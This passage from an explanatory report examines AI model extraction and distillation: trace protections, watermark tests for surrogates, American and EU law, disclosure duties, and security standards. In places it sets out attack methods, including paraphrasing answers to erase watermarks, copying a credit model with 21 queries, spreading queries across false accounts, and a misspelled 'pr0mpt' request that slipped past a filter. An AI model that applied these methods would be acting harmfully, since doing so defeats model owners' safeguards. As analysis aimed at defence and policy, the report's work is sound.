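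Even at a success rate of 0.2%, the company that tried 12,000 wordings on Claude would have found about 24 that worked. The provider would then have to find and block those wordings before the copier could use them on a large scale.

The safeguards also cause problems for honest developers, many of whom save money by replacing old messages in a long conversation with a summary or trimming the output of a tool. Under the new rules, any such edit makes the API discard the reasoning that came after it. The model then has to redo the reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends adding to the history without editing it, or using its own compression feature, which preserves the reasoning.

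Anthropic made similar changes in October. According to 日本時事新聞, the company said the changes had cut the reasoning extracted on its own platform by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. For a service with ten million requests a day, that could mean thousands of wrongly blocked requests, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests. OpenAI's report has no comparable figure for false positives.

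### Customers who need the reasoning

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise AI agents. A trace isn't always reliable, but it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. Without it, a customer may find out only after the agent has deleted something. OpenAI already hid its raw traces before November, so the objection applies more to the whole policy than to the latest fixes.

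OpenAI defends the policy by arguing that large numbers of exact traces, even from permitted work, teach skills that a copier can apply to other tasks. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports the company's further warning that a surrogate can gain dangerous abilities in cybersecurity or biology without the original's safety protections. This is a serious reason to protect traces, but it doesn't address O’Shei's point that customers lose a way of catching mistakes.

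A customer who is investigating one failed run needs only a few traces, so a provider could release small numbers on request. But a copier with a thousand accounts could request one trace through each and collect as many as the *s1* experiment used. Releasing traces only to customers who have proved their identity would reduce that risk. Other customers can still log every action an agent takes and require approval before it does anything irreversible, but they can't learn from the log why the agent chose an action.

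### Marks that a surrogate inherits

If the copier gets the answers anyway, the owner may want to prove it later. One common kind of watermark changes the target's word choices. At each step, a secret key and the last few tokens select a quarter of the vocabulary, and the target adds 2 to the logit of every token on that list. If the probabilities were otherwise evenly spread, this would raise the share of listed tokens in the target's text from 25% to about 71%. Readers see nothing odd, though the target sometimes picks a slightly worse word. A surrogate trained on enough of this text may inherit a faint preference for the listed tokens.

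To test a suspect model, the owner has it write *N* tokens and counts how many, *G*, are on the secret lists. The result is

*z* = (*G* − 0.25*N*) / √(*N* × 0.25 × 0.75)

Suppose the suspect writes 10,000 tokens, of which 2,630 are on the lists. An unmarked model would average 2,500, with a standard deviation of 43, so *z* is 3.0. The p-value, the probability of a count at least that high by chance, is about 0.0013, or one in 740. With 1,000 tokens and the same share, *z* would be 0.95 and the p-value 0.17, so the result could easily be due to chance.

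Liu and colleagues tested this method, called Radioactivity, along with two others. GINSEW hides a wave pattern in the target's token probabilities, and ADFP adjusts the target's word choice to leave a fingerprint in the surrogate. Neither gave usable evidence. ADFP's best p-value was 0.88. GINSEW's scores were all smaller than a billionth of a billionth, so the differences between them look like rounding noise, though the team interprets one as a signal. The three marks did little damage to the surrogates, as one would expect of methods meant only to identify them. A thousand answers may be too few, and a mark could show up much better after millions.

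### How false ownership claims arise

The Radioactivity results illustrate how an owner could accuse the wrong developer. The table gives the p-value for surrogates trained on marked answers and for otherwise identical surrogates trained on unmarked answers.

| Attack | Trained on unmarked answers | Trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
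| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |

Chance should produce the marked QEDKS surrogate's result about once in 40 million tests, but the surrogate that never saw the mark gave practically the same result. An owner who tested only the marked one would think the case was overwhelming. With SODA, an owner who treated any p-value below 0.05 as proof would accuse the unmarked surrogate and clear the marked one.

The formula treats each token as a separate piece of evidence, which can be wrong when text repeats. Suppose a model often produces a stock phrase of ten tokens, six of which are on the secret lists. If the phrase appears 100 times in the 10,000 tokens, those 1,000 tokens include 600 listed ones instead of the expected 250. That alone raises *z* to about 8, even if the rest of the text is average. Owners can reduce the problem by counting each repeated phrase once and by running the same test on models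 that were certainly never trained on the marked text.

Testing many models can also produce false claims. An owner who screens 200 innocent models and accuses any with a p-value below 0.01 should expect to accuse two of them. Even a genuine mark shows only that marked text was in the training data. The developer might have collected it from public web pages where customers had posted the target's answers, without querying the target.

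In 2024 Jian Liu and colleagues showed that a dishonest owner can construct test inputs that make an independent model look stolen. An owner who chooses the test questions after seeing the suspect model could rig them, so a neutral party should either choose the questions or hold a record of them from before the owner saw the model.

Lineage tests need no mark, but they do not reliably distinguish a copy from a related model. Liu and colleagues tried one called DuFFin. Their version used 508 multiple-choice questions and counted how often each suspect model chose the same option as the target model.

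| Model | Role | Agreement with target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Control | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Control | 54.7% |
| QEDKS surrogate | Extracted | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Control | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Control | 27.8% |
| SODA surrogate | Extracted | 25.4% |
| SeqKD surrogate | Extracted | 25.2% |

The control agreed with the target more than the extracted model did in ten of the twelve possible pairings, so the test did worse than chance. However, three of the four controls are Qwen models from the same developer as the target, so some of their agreement probably reflects shared training data and methods. Real cases have the same complication, because two developers who train on similar public data may produce models that make similar mistakes.

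### Rewriting the answers to remove a mark

A copier who suspects a mark can reword the answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues tested this with the SeqKD copier, using either a paraphrasing model called DIPPER to rewrite the marked answers or a translation model to turn them into French and back into English. The copier knew neither the secret key nor the detector's results. The figures below are for Radioactivity.

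| Training answers | P-value | Accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 0.901 | 58.3% | 0.37 |
| Marked | 0.309 | 58.1% | 0.38 |
| Marked, then paraphrased | 0.528 | 56.1% | 0.17 |
| Marked, then translated | 0.797 | 48.6% | 0.09 |

Both methods moved the p-value back towards that of the unmarked surrogate. But a p-value of 0.309 isn't evidence of copying in the first place, so there was no reliable signal to remove. With GINSEW, paraphrasing raised the score and translation lowered it. ADFP's score was zero throughout.

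The damage to the surrogate is much clearer. Across the three marks, translation lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points, probably in part because it garbles formulas and other exact text. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, and by almost nothing with GINSEW, though it more than halved the similarity to the target. A copier who wants a working product and doesn't care whether it sounds like the original could accept that loss. This test was too small to show whether paraphrasing would also erase a strong mark, of the kind that might survive a much larger campaign.

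## Whether the law treats extraction as theft or as a breach

An owner who can prove that a rival copied its model still has to show that the copying was illegal. Under American law, the four main claims are trade secret misappropriation, breach of contract, computer misuse and copyright infringement. When the copier used ordinary accounts, breach of contract is usually the easiest to prove and copyright infringement the hardest. A trade secret claim depends on what the copier took and how it got access.

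### Whether the model's answers are secret

The U.S. Code protects information as a trade secret only if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also be valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means.

A well-guarded weights file meets both conditions. Ordinary answers almost certainly don't, because the company sends them to anyone who pays. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, asks whether confidential details can still be a trade secret if a model freely gives them out. Hidden reasoning traces are more likely to qualify, because the steps providers take to hide them are good evidence of reasonable measures. Those measures don't have to be perfect, so a bug that leaks some traces doesn't necessarily end the protection. A provider that knew about the bug and ignored it would have a weaker case.

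Trade secret law may not protect the weights of a simple model. Customers can calculate a small credit model's weights from a few of the probabilities it returns, so a copier could argue that the weights are "readily ascertainable" and were never a trade secret.

### Whether the copier used improper means

The owner must also show that the copier acquired the secret by improper means. The U.S. Code (2021) lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy as examples, and it expressly excludes reverse engineering. Reverse engineering means working backwards from a finished product to find out how it works. For example, a carmaker may buy a rival's engine, take it apart and build a similar one. According to the ABA's *Reverse Engineering* (2017), a chapter in a handbook for lawyers, every state's trade secret law permits reverse engineering.

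Extraction looks a lot like reverse engineering. The copier buys a model's answers and works backwards from them, sometimes by solving equations for the model's weights.

The owner can reply that the exception for reverse engineering protects only people who obtained the product honestly. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court gave reverse engineering as an example of discovery by "fair and honest means". A copier who signs up with a false name and a stolen card has made a misrepresentation, which the statute lists as an improper means. The defence is much stronger for a copier who uses its real name and only breaks the terms of service. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that breaking a licence term against reverse engineering did not by itself count as improper means.

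A contract may matter more in the European Union. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive has a similar test for secrecy and allows people to study and test products they obtained lawfully, but its preamble allows contracts to restrict this right. National courts would have to decide whether a ban on training with a model's answers is such a restriction. The directive also prohibits acquiring secrets in ways "contrary to honest commercial practices".

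### The nearest precedent

The most useful American precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife sold access to a database of life-insurance premiums, and anyone could look up individual quotes for free on a website. A competitor's bot collected more than 43 million of them. Proskauer's *Wholesale Scraping of Public Data May Be Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2020) reports that the federal appeals court thought looking up quotes by hand would generally be lawful, but using a bot to take large parts of the database could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

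The case returned to the same court, which in 2024 upheld a finding of misappropriation. Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret* explains that the judges considered how much of the database the competitor had taken and whether anyone could feasibly have compiled that much without a bot.

*Compulife* helps model owners because it shows that many individually permitted requests can add up to misappropriation. But model extraction differs from that case in three ways. Compulife's secret was its database, and every quote was a piece of it, whereas a model's answers aren't pieces of its weights. A database also has a fixed size, so a court can estimate what share of it somebody took, but a model can write an unlimited number of answers. Finally, Compulife offered its free website to people, so using a bot was an abuse of it. An API is meant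 for programs, and honest customers automate millions of queries.

Winston & Strawn's *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Scraping Publicly Available Data May Constitute Trade Secret* (2020) notes that the competitors were also accused of posing as licensees to get into the database. This alleged deception is closer to the documented extraction campaigns, in which resellers opened accounts with false identities. An owner would probably do better to base its case on deception and hidden reasoning than on the number of queries.

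### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

OpenEvidence, an American company that makes an AI tool for doctors, tested some of these arguments in three lawsuits in 2025. It accused Pathway Medical, a competitor, of trying to extract its system prompt, the hidden instructions that tell a model how to behave. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence alleged the use of stolen medical credentials and sued for computer fraud and breach of contract as well as trade secret theft. In the complaint, OpenEvidence quoted a message in which the user asked whether bacitracin was a certain type of antibiotic and then asked for the tool's "pr0mpt", apparently misspelled to get past a filter.

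Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, it argued that OpenEvidence hadn't alleged access to anything non-public and that prompting a public interface was lawful reverse engineering. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025, after another defendant, Doximity, had bought Pathway, so the judge never had to rule on these arguments. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity.

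The suit against a third company, Veracity Health, ended in a settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). In September 2025, Doximity had asked a judge to dismiss the remaining case, and by November rivals were accusing OpenEvidence of using the courts to harass competitors, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025).

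Even a win for OpenEvidence would only partly help an owner whose model had been copied by distillation. A successful attack on a system prompt returns the actual text of a document that someone wrote and kept hidden, whereas distilling a model from its ordinary answers never yields a hidden document.

### Breach of contract

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. Customers accept those terms when they open an account, so the owner can sue a customer who copies a model for breach of contract without having to prove that anything was secret or that anyone broke in.

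Getting a useful remedy is harder. Contract damages normally compensate for losses that the breach caused, so the owner would have to show how much business it lost to the surrogate, not what the original model cost to develop. The contract also binds only those who agreed to it, which may include a reseller but not the laboratory that bought the answers. If the laboratory is in China, collecting on an American judgment may also be difficult.

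Copyright law might also block a contract claim. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed contract claims over the scraping of public posts from X, partly because they would have given X something like a private copyright in its users' posts. A copier could make the same argument about a model's answers. The model's owner could reply that it is enforcing the rules of a paid service, not controlling public posts, and other courts may find that persuasive. In practice, the owner's most useful contractual right is to close the copier's account, which doesn't require going to court.

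### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or beyond what the user has permission to access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. Someone who copies a model through a valid account, and breaks only the rule against training on its answers, is in a similar position.

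Using a stolen API key is the clearest violation of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, since the copier never had permission to use that account. Returning after a ban is also risky. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaching the terms of use wasn't enough for liability under the Act, but that Power Ventures acted without authorisation when it continued after Facebook had told it to stop. A model owner that wants to rely on the Act should therefore send the copier a clear written notice, if it can identify the copier.

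The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in their September advisory that Chinese companies gain "unauthorized access" to American models and so violate the terms of use. That reasonably describes using false accounts and evading blocks, but after *Van Buren* it isn't safe to assume that every breach of the terms is a crime. EU law has a comparable limit, in a 2013 directive that requires member states to criminalise unauthorised access that infringes "a security measure". Getting around an identity check might qualify, but using an account opened honestly for a forbidden purpose probably wouldn't.

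### Copyright

The owner's copyright claim is weak because American copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that writing a prompt generally doesn't make someone the author of what a model returns, so most answers probably have no copyright. OpenAI's terms also assign to the customer any rights the company has in the answers. Even where copyright applies, it protects the wording of a text, not the facts or methods that a surrogate mostly learns.

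Copyright may protect text that people wrote, such as a system prompt. OpenEvidence made this argument in its suit against Pathway, where it also claimed that the defendants had gained access to copyrighted material by hacking.

The EU has a separate right that protects databases from bulk copying, but it is unlikely to help the developer of a copied model. In a 2004 case about horse-racing fixtures, the EU's highest court held that the right rewards investment in collecting existing data, not in creating new data, and a model creates its answers.

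### Whether a company has to report extraction

Suppose a listed company discovers that 1,000 accounts with false names collected a million answers from its model over 30 days. All the logins were valid and no file left the network.

The main American rule comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since 2023, it has required publicly traded companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence", or a series of related ones, that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems or the information in them. A thousand accounts run by one copier could easily count as a related series. Using false names is also a good argument that the access was unauthorised, even though the logins were valid.

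A company whose model was copied through its answers could reasonably conclude that no incident had occurred, because the model wrote those answers for the people who asked and the copier exposed no confidential information. That conclusion would be much harder to defend if the copier had used a bug to recover hidden reasoning. The company would then have to decide whether the loss was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, although it probably couldn't see what the copier had built.

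Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, an incident is any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, whether or not the access was authorised. A 2024 regulation sets out when an incident is significant for cloud providers and certain other digital businesses. One test is whether it caused, or could cause, the "exfiltration" of the company's trade secrets. Another is a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. If an incident meets either test, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. Whether selling access to a model makes a company a cloud provider may depend on how it runs the service.

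| What the copier obtained | SEC rule | NIS2, if it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | Probably no incident | Probably no incident |
| Hidden reasoning, through a bug | Probably an incident; reportable if material | Probably an incident; reportable if the reasoning is a trade secret |
| Weights calculated from permitted answers | Arguable | Arguable; reportable if the weights are a trade secret |

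A model's owner can't take opposite positions in court and with regulators. If it sues a copier for taking a trade secret, a European regulator may ask why it didn't report the loss. An owner can still disclose extraction voluntarily, as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance typically pays for investigation, legal advice, restoring data, lost income while systems are down, and claims by people whose data leaked. Most of these costs don't arise when a copier uses valid accounts and the service keeps running. Policies also commonly require a security failure or unauthorised access, and it is disputed whether copying through a valid login counts as either.

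The biggest loss from extraction is the reduced value of the model, but many policies exclude the value of trade secrets and other intellectual property. A standard policy will probably cover part of the investigation at most. A customer whose API key was stolen has a better claim, because someone clearly used its account without permission, but its policy may not cover the resulting usage bill. Separate intellectual property insurance often pays for lawsuits but not for the lost value. Because policies differ so much, an owner should describe a specific extraction scenario to its insurer and ask for a written answer.

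### American policy in December 2026

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) argues that computer fraud and trade secret law are probably not enough against large, state-affiliated campaigns. By December 2026, the government had issued memoranda and members of Congress had written bills, but the main bill on extraction had not become law.

NSTM-4, the White House memorandum of April 2026, is a policy statement and not a binding rule, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* lists its commitments: to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good practices with them, and "explore" ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. Antitrust law is an obstacle to coordination, the article adds, because competitors that exchange information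 risk breaking it, and company lawyers tend to be cautious without official guidance. The article proposes a formal statement that sharing narrow security information is acceptable, like the one American regulators issued for cybersecurity in 2014.

In June, President Trump signed a second memorandum, NSPM-11, which tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that it also calls for protecting models from distillation.

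The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) by 43 votes to 0 in April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill still hadn't passed in mid-November, when Hansen urged Congress to approve it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign copiers and the resellers that supply them with accounts. The government would then publish a list of attackers and consider restricting American exports to them. The president could also choose to freeze their assets.

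The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, broadly defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The copier must also have evaded access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms that forbid training on the model's answers. Breaking a company's terms could therefore lead to sanctions even if the copier did not lie.

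That version also extends beyond China and Russia. Any foreign person who carries out such an attack becomes an "entity of concern", including a French start-up that trained on Claude's answers in breach of the terms. An American company that did the same wouldn't count, so the bill wouldn't cover xAI's partial distillation of OpenAI's models.

Maldonado wants Congress to target only cases that combine deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction, because terms of service are private contracts that companies can change at will. Maldonado also asks for explicit protection for academic research and security testing, and for a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list. The public summary seems especially sensible, since the agencies accused Moonshot in their September advisory of exploiting a model that anyone may download.

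Export restrictions might not stop the queries either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October the US government hadn't added any company for distillation to the Entity List, its main list of restricted foreign buyers. Zhipu had been on that list since January 2025 for other reasons, but Anthropic still attributed millions of exchanges to it in the summer of 2026. A listing can make chips and other American technology harder to buy, which may deter some companies, but it doesn't block accounts opened through a reseller.

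The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan House bill made public on 22 October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) points out in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the normal sharing among developers of open models. A definition based on false accounts and evaded restrictions would be easier to apply than one based on the training method, because honest and dishonest developers use the same method.

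Support for penalties is still growing in Congress. In November, a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) recommended penalising illicit extraction. However, Zhou reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, suggested that companies' technical defences could make immediate government intervention less necessary.

### The argument over the word "theft"

Critics object that American AI developers are poorly placed to accuse anyone of theft because they trained their own models on other people's work without permission. Johnson notes that media organisations, artists and other creators are suing the developers over this. In an earlier article, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, Johnson (2026) calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

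The objection is particularly strong when a developer relies on its own terms of service against extraction. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had scraped users' posts for training in breach of Reddit's terms. Anthropic disputes the claim. A developer that denies a website's terms can stop it from training on the site's pages will find it awkward to enforce its own terms against a rival that trains on its model's answers.

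Developers accused of hypocrisy can reply that their own training was lawful. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, an exception to copyright. He also ruled that keeping a library of pirated books was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The fair use ruling supports the developers' reply, but it also helps copiers. If a company may train on copyrighted books, it is hard to see why copyright should stop another company from training on a model's answers, which probably have no author.

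A better reply, from Maldonado, is that the wrong is the fraud and the evasion of access controls, not the distillation. This argument doesn't depend on the developer's own record. A shop that owes money to its suppliers can still object to customers who pay with stolen cards. Similarly, American courts can deny some remedies because of a claimant's misconduct, but generally only if the misconduct is closely connected to the claim.

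Supporters of government action also argue that copied models may lose their safeguards and end up in military use. That danger could justify sanctions even if the developer deserved no sympathy, but it has no bearing on whether the developer owns what was copied.

"Theft" accurately describes taking a weights file. "Breach of contract" is more accurate than "theft" when a company trains on answers from an account in its own name, and "fraud" is more accurate when it uses false identities or stolen cards. The critics have a good case against developers who claim to own everything a rival can learn from their models, but not against developers who complain that a copier lied to get access.

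## What security standards and audits ask about extraction

A company that wants to convince a customer, an insurer or a court that it protects its model often starts by showing an audit certificate. The certificate is usually for a general security standard that doesn't mention extraction. Most newer documents about AI do mention it, but few call for a test, and none sets a minimum cost for copying a model.

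### General security audits

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for running a security programme. A company lists its risks, decides how to treat each one, and compares its decisions with 93 reference controls, such as managing access rights, keeping logs and preventing data leaks. An outside auditor then checks that the company has done this and follows its own rules. The current edition, from 2022, doesn't mention model extraction. The auditor can ask what the company did about extraction if it is on the company's list of risks, but otherwise the subject may never come up.

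SOC 2, an American scheme, works in a similar way. An accounting firm examines a company's controls against published criteria, either on a single date (a Type 1 report) or over several months (Type 2). One criterion requires the company to watch for anomalies that could indicate malicious acts. Extraction could count, but the company decides which anomalies to watch for. If it watches for failed logins and malware, the auditor checks that someone followed up on a sample of the resulting alarms.

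In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into an agreed list of systems within an agreed time. Testers who examine an API will check whether they can get in without a valid key or read another customer's data. They may also check whether the API limits requests at all. They won't normally train a surrogate model on the API's answers unless the client asks, because that is a different job. A clean report therefore generally doesn't show whether the model can be extracted.

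ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, comes closer to addressing extraction. Its guidance lists model stealing as an example of an AI-specific security threat, but the company still decides how serious the threat is and what to do about it.

### Catalogues that name the attack

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists extraction as AML.T0024.002 and describes copying by distillation. In the July 2026 version, MITRE gives the technique its highest maturity rating, "Realized", which means that attackers have used it in real incidents. It gives only a "Feasible" rating to two related attacks that use a model's answers to learn about its training data.

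The catalogue lists theft "via traditional cyber means" as a separate technique, AML.T0025, under "Enterprise", and lists extraction under three types of AI system. The distinction is sensible, but a security team that looks only at the enterprise techniques will plan for file theft and overlook the copying of a model through its answers.

A team that does find the entry gets little help from MITRE D3FEND, the companion catalogue of defences, because its page for extraction lists no artifacts to monitor. MITRE's pages for *AI Intellectual Property Theft* and *AI Model Inference API Access*, which covers the ordinary queries that extraction depends on, list none either. Most likely, nobody has yet identified the artifacts for many of the AI techniques.

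*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks. NIST approved this edition, AI 100-2 E2025, in March 2025. HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations* lists model extraction among the threats the report covers. The taxonomy gives organisations common terms for attacks and defences, and the report warns that determined attackers can get around defences such as query limits. It doesn't set requirements, so an organisation can't pass or fail it.

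The low end of the RAND guide's difficulty rating applies to models without safeguards such as access controls or query limits, and RAND expects models with complex outputs to be harder to copy. Such ratings can help a company decide whether to investigate, but they describe models in general, so a lender can't use them to estimate how many queries it would take to copy its own credit model.

### How OWASP's entry for model theft disappeared

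OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a free list of the ten main risks for applications built on large language models. In an early version, entry *LLM10* was called "Model Theft". Its examples were an attacker breaking into a company's model storage, a disgruntled employee leaking a model, and someone copying a model through API queries.

OWASP's 2025 list dropped the separate entry for model theft and moved copying through queries to *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which also covers attacks that overload a service or run up its bills. OWASP grouped these attacks because they all depend on a service that allows "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one run of the model).

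That is only partly true of extraction. A simple model can be copied with a few dozen queries, which is not excessive, and a large campaign can be spread across many accounts so that each one's use looks moderate. OWASP recommends limiting how many requests "a single source entity" can make, which does little against a copier with a thousand accounts. It also recommends restricting access to probabilities and the logit-bias setting, which would help against the attack on a model's final layer. None of the entry's 15 recommendations includes a test for extraction or a figure for any limit.

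The entry also confusingly separates "model extraction via API" from "functional model replication", in which an attacker trains another model on the target's answers. It claims that replication circumvents query-based methods, but an attacker has to query the target to get those answers.

OWASP (2026) replaced this list on 3 August. None of the ten categories that SC Media lists is called model theft. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security company Invicti, Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth and now concentrates on attackers who spend little to trigger expensive computation. The entry calls for spending caps and for limits that count tokens as well as requests. A token limit would slow down a copier who collects long answers. A spending cap protects a customer whose stolen key is running up a bill, but a copier who pays for its own queries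 looks like a good customer in the billing records.

The new ranking also draws on evidence that probably undercounts extraction. Invicti reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, classified 6,639 of them, and gave this data a quarter of the weight in the ranking. A vote among practitioners made up the rest. Vulnerability databases mainly record software flaws, and someone with a valid account can copy a model without exploiting one. OWASP found a similar distortion with prompt injection, in which hidden or malicious instructions take control of a model. Practitioners voted it the top risk, but it would have missed the top ten on incident data alone.

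OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, first published in November 2025, is more useful here because it includes a test for model extraction, in which the tester queries the model and tries to build a surrogate. The guide is voluntary, and a company can follow the top-ten list without using it.

### Requirements and drafts

The European standards body ETSI has gone further than most. Its baseline for AI security, EN 304 223, requires developers who offer an API to outsiders to apply controls against attacks through it, and gives rate limiting as an example of how to hinder reverse engineering. It also requires security testing before release, but only recommends checking whether users could reverse-engineer non-public aspects of the model from its outputs. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

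American guidance of this kind was still unfinished in late 2026. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) wrote a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and held three working sessions in the spring. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's page in November, still gave its status as "Reviewing Comments". (NIST renamed the project because a September executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".)

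NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to AI through overlays, which select controls from the catalogue and adjust them for one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes the project. A January draft for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive models (NIST, 2026) was an annotated outline for discussion at a workshop. The House bill that would have NIST write standards on distillation hasn't become law.

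The catalogue's Data Mining Protection control (AC-23) would suit extraction well. It suggests limiting the number and frequency of database queries, restricting the kinds of answers and alerting staff to unusual queries, which are old methods of inference control. But NIST wrote the control for databases and doesn't include it in its standard sets for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so most organisations that use the catalogue don't have to apply it. An overlay could extend the control to models.

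### Standards that protect the weights

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its security commitments apply to the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm. Developers who sign must protect these models against unauthorised access and theft, and must have their security tested. The detailed measures mostly concern encrypting the weights, restricting who can reach them, and hardening the software that handles them.

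The five security levels in RAND's 2024 study of weight security also mainly describe how hard it is to steal the weights file. They range from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. The study counts extraction and distillation among its 38 ways of attacking a model, but a high security level is poor evidence of protection against them, because a developer could reach one and still sell answers to someone who uses a false name and copies the model.

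The table compares all these documents. A "no" in the third column means the document doesn't require a test specifically for extraction, though it may call for other security tests.

| Document or audit | Names extraction? | Requires an extraction test? | Measure or threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 (2022) | No | No | No |
| SOC 2 | No | No | No |
| Penetration test | Only if the client asks | Only if the client asks | Only if the client sets one |
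| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Yes, as an example | No | No |
| MITRE's ATLAS (July 2026) | Yes | No | No |
| NIST AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| NIST's Cyber SI Profile | No final text | No final text | No final text |
| NIST's control overlays | No final text | No final text | No final text |
| OWASP's 2025 list | Yes, within a wider entry | No | No |
| OWASP's 2026 list | Not as a separate category | No | No |
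| OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* | Yes | Describes one, but is voluntary | No binding pass mark |
| RAND's AI security guide | Yes | No | General ratings only |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes, as reverse engineering | Recommends checking outputs | No |
| EU code of practice | Model theft, mainly of weights | No | No |

### How an audited model can still be cheap to copy

Suppose a lender offers a credit model through an API. The model is a logistic regression with 20 inputs, and it returns exact probabilities. The lender's security team has read ATLAS, so it lists extraction as a risk and limits each account to 1,000 queries a day to address it. The team reviews the limit every year.

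The auditor finds the risk on the list, confirms that the limit is switched on, and checks in the logs that the system blocked the accounts that exceeded it. A manager has signed the annual review, and penetration testers fail to get past the login. Everyone has done their job properly, and the lender passes the audit.

A model of this kind has 20 weights and one constant, so someone can calculate all 21 values with 21 queries. The query limit would let one account copy the model 47 times a day. Nobody noticed because the auditor only checked that the limit worked as designed, not how many queries a copy takes. Lowering the limit to 20 a day would delay copying only until the next day. Returning only a label instead of a probability would hinder copying more, but an audit of the query limit wouldn't lead anyone to consider that change.

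Certificates haven't prevented the copying of large language models either. Anthropic obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025 and also holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, yet it attributed about 190 million exchanges to five copiers in 2026. The certificates show that a company manages its risks in an orderly way, which probably helped Anthropic find the copiers, but they don't measure how much a copier can extract.

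### The case for leaving out the numbers

Defenders of these standards can fairly reply that a standard sets a process and leaves the details to the organisation, which knows its own systems. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to decide what to measure and how. Many controls in SP 800-53 contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as the number of failed logins that locks an account.

This reply is a strong argument against any universal threshold for extraction. A thousand queries are enough to copy the lender's model dozens of times, but they would capture very little of a frontier model's general ability. A threshold would also go out of date as attacks improved. Liu and colleagues' comparison of defences showed that a test's result depends on who plays the copier, so a company that had to meet a fixed number could choose the copier its defences handled best.

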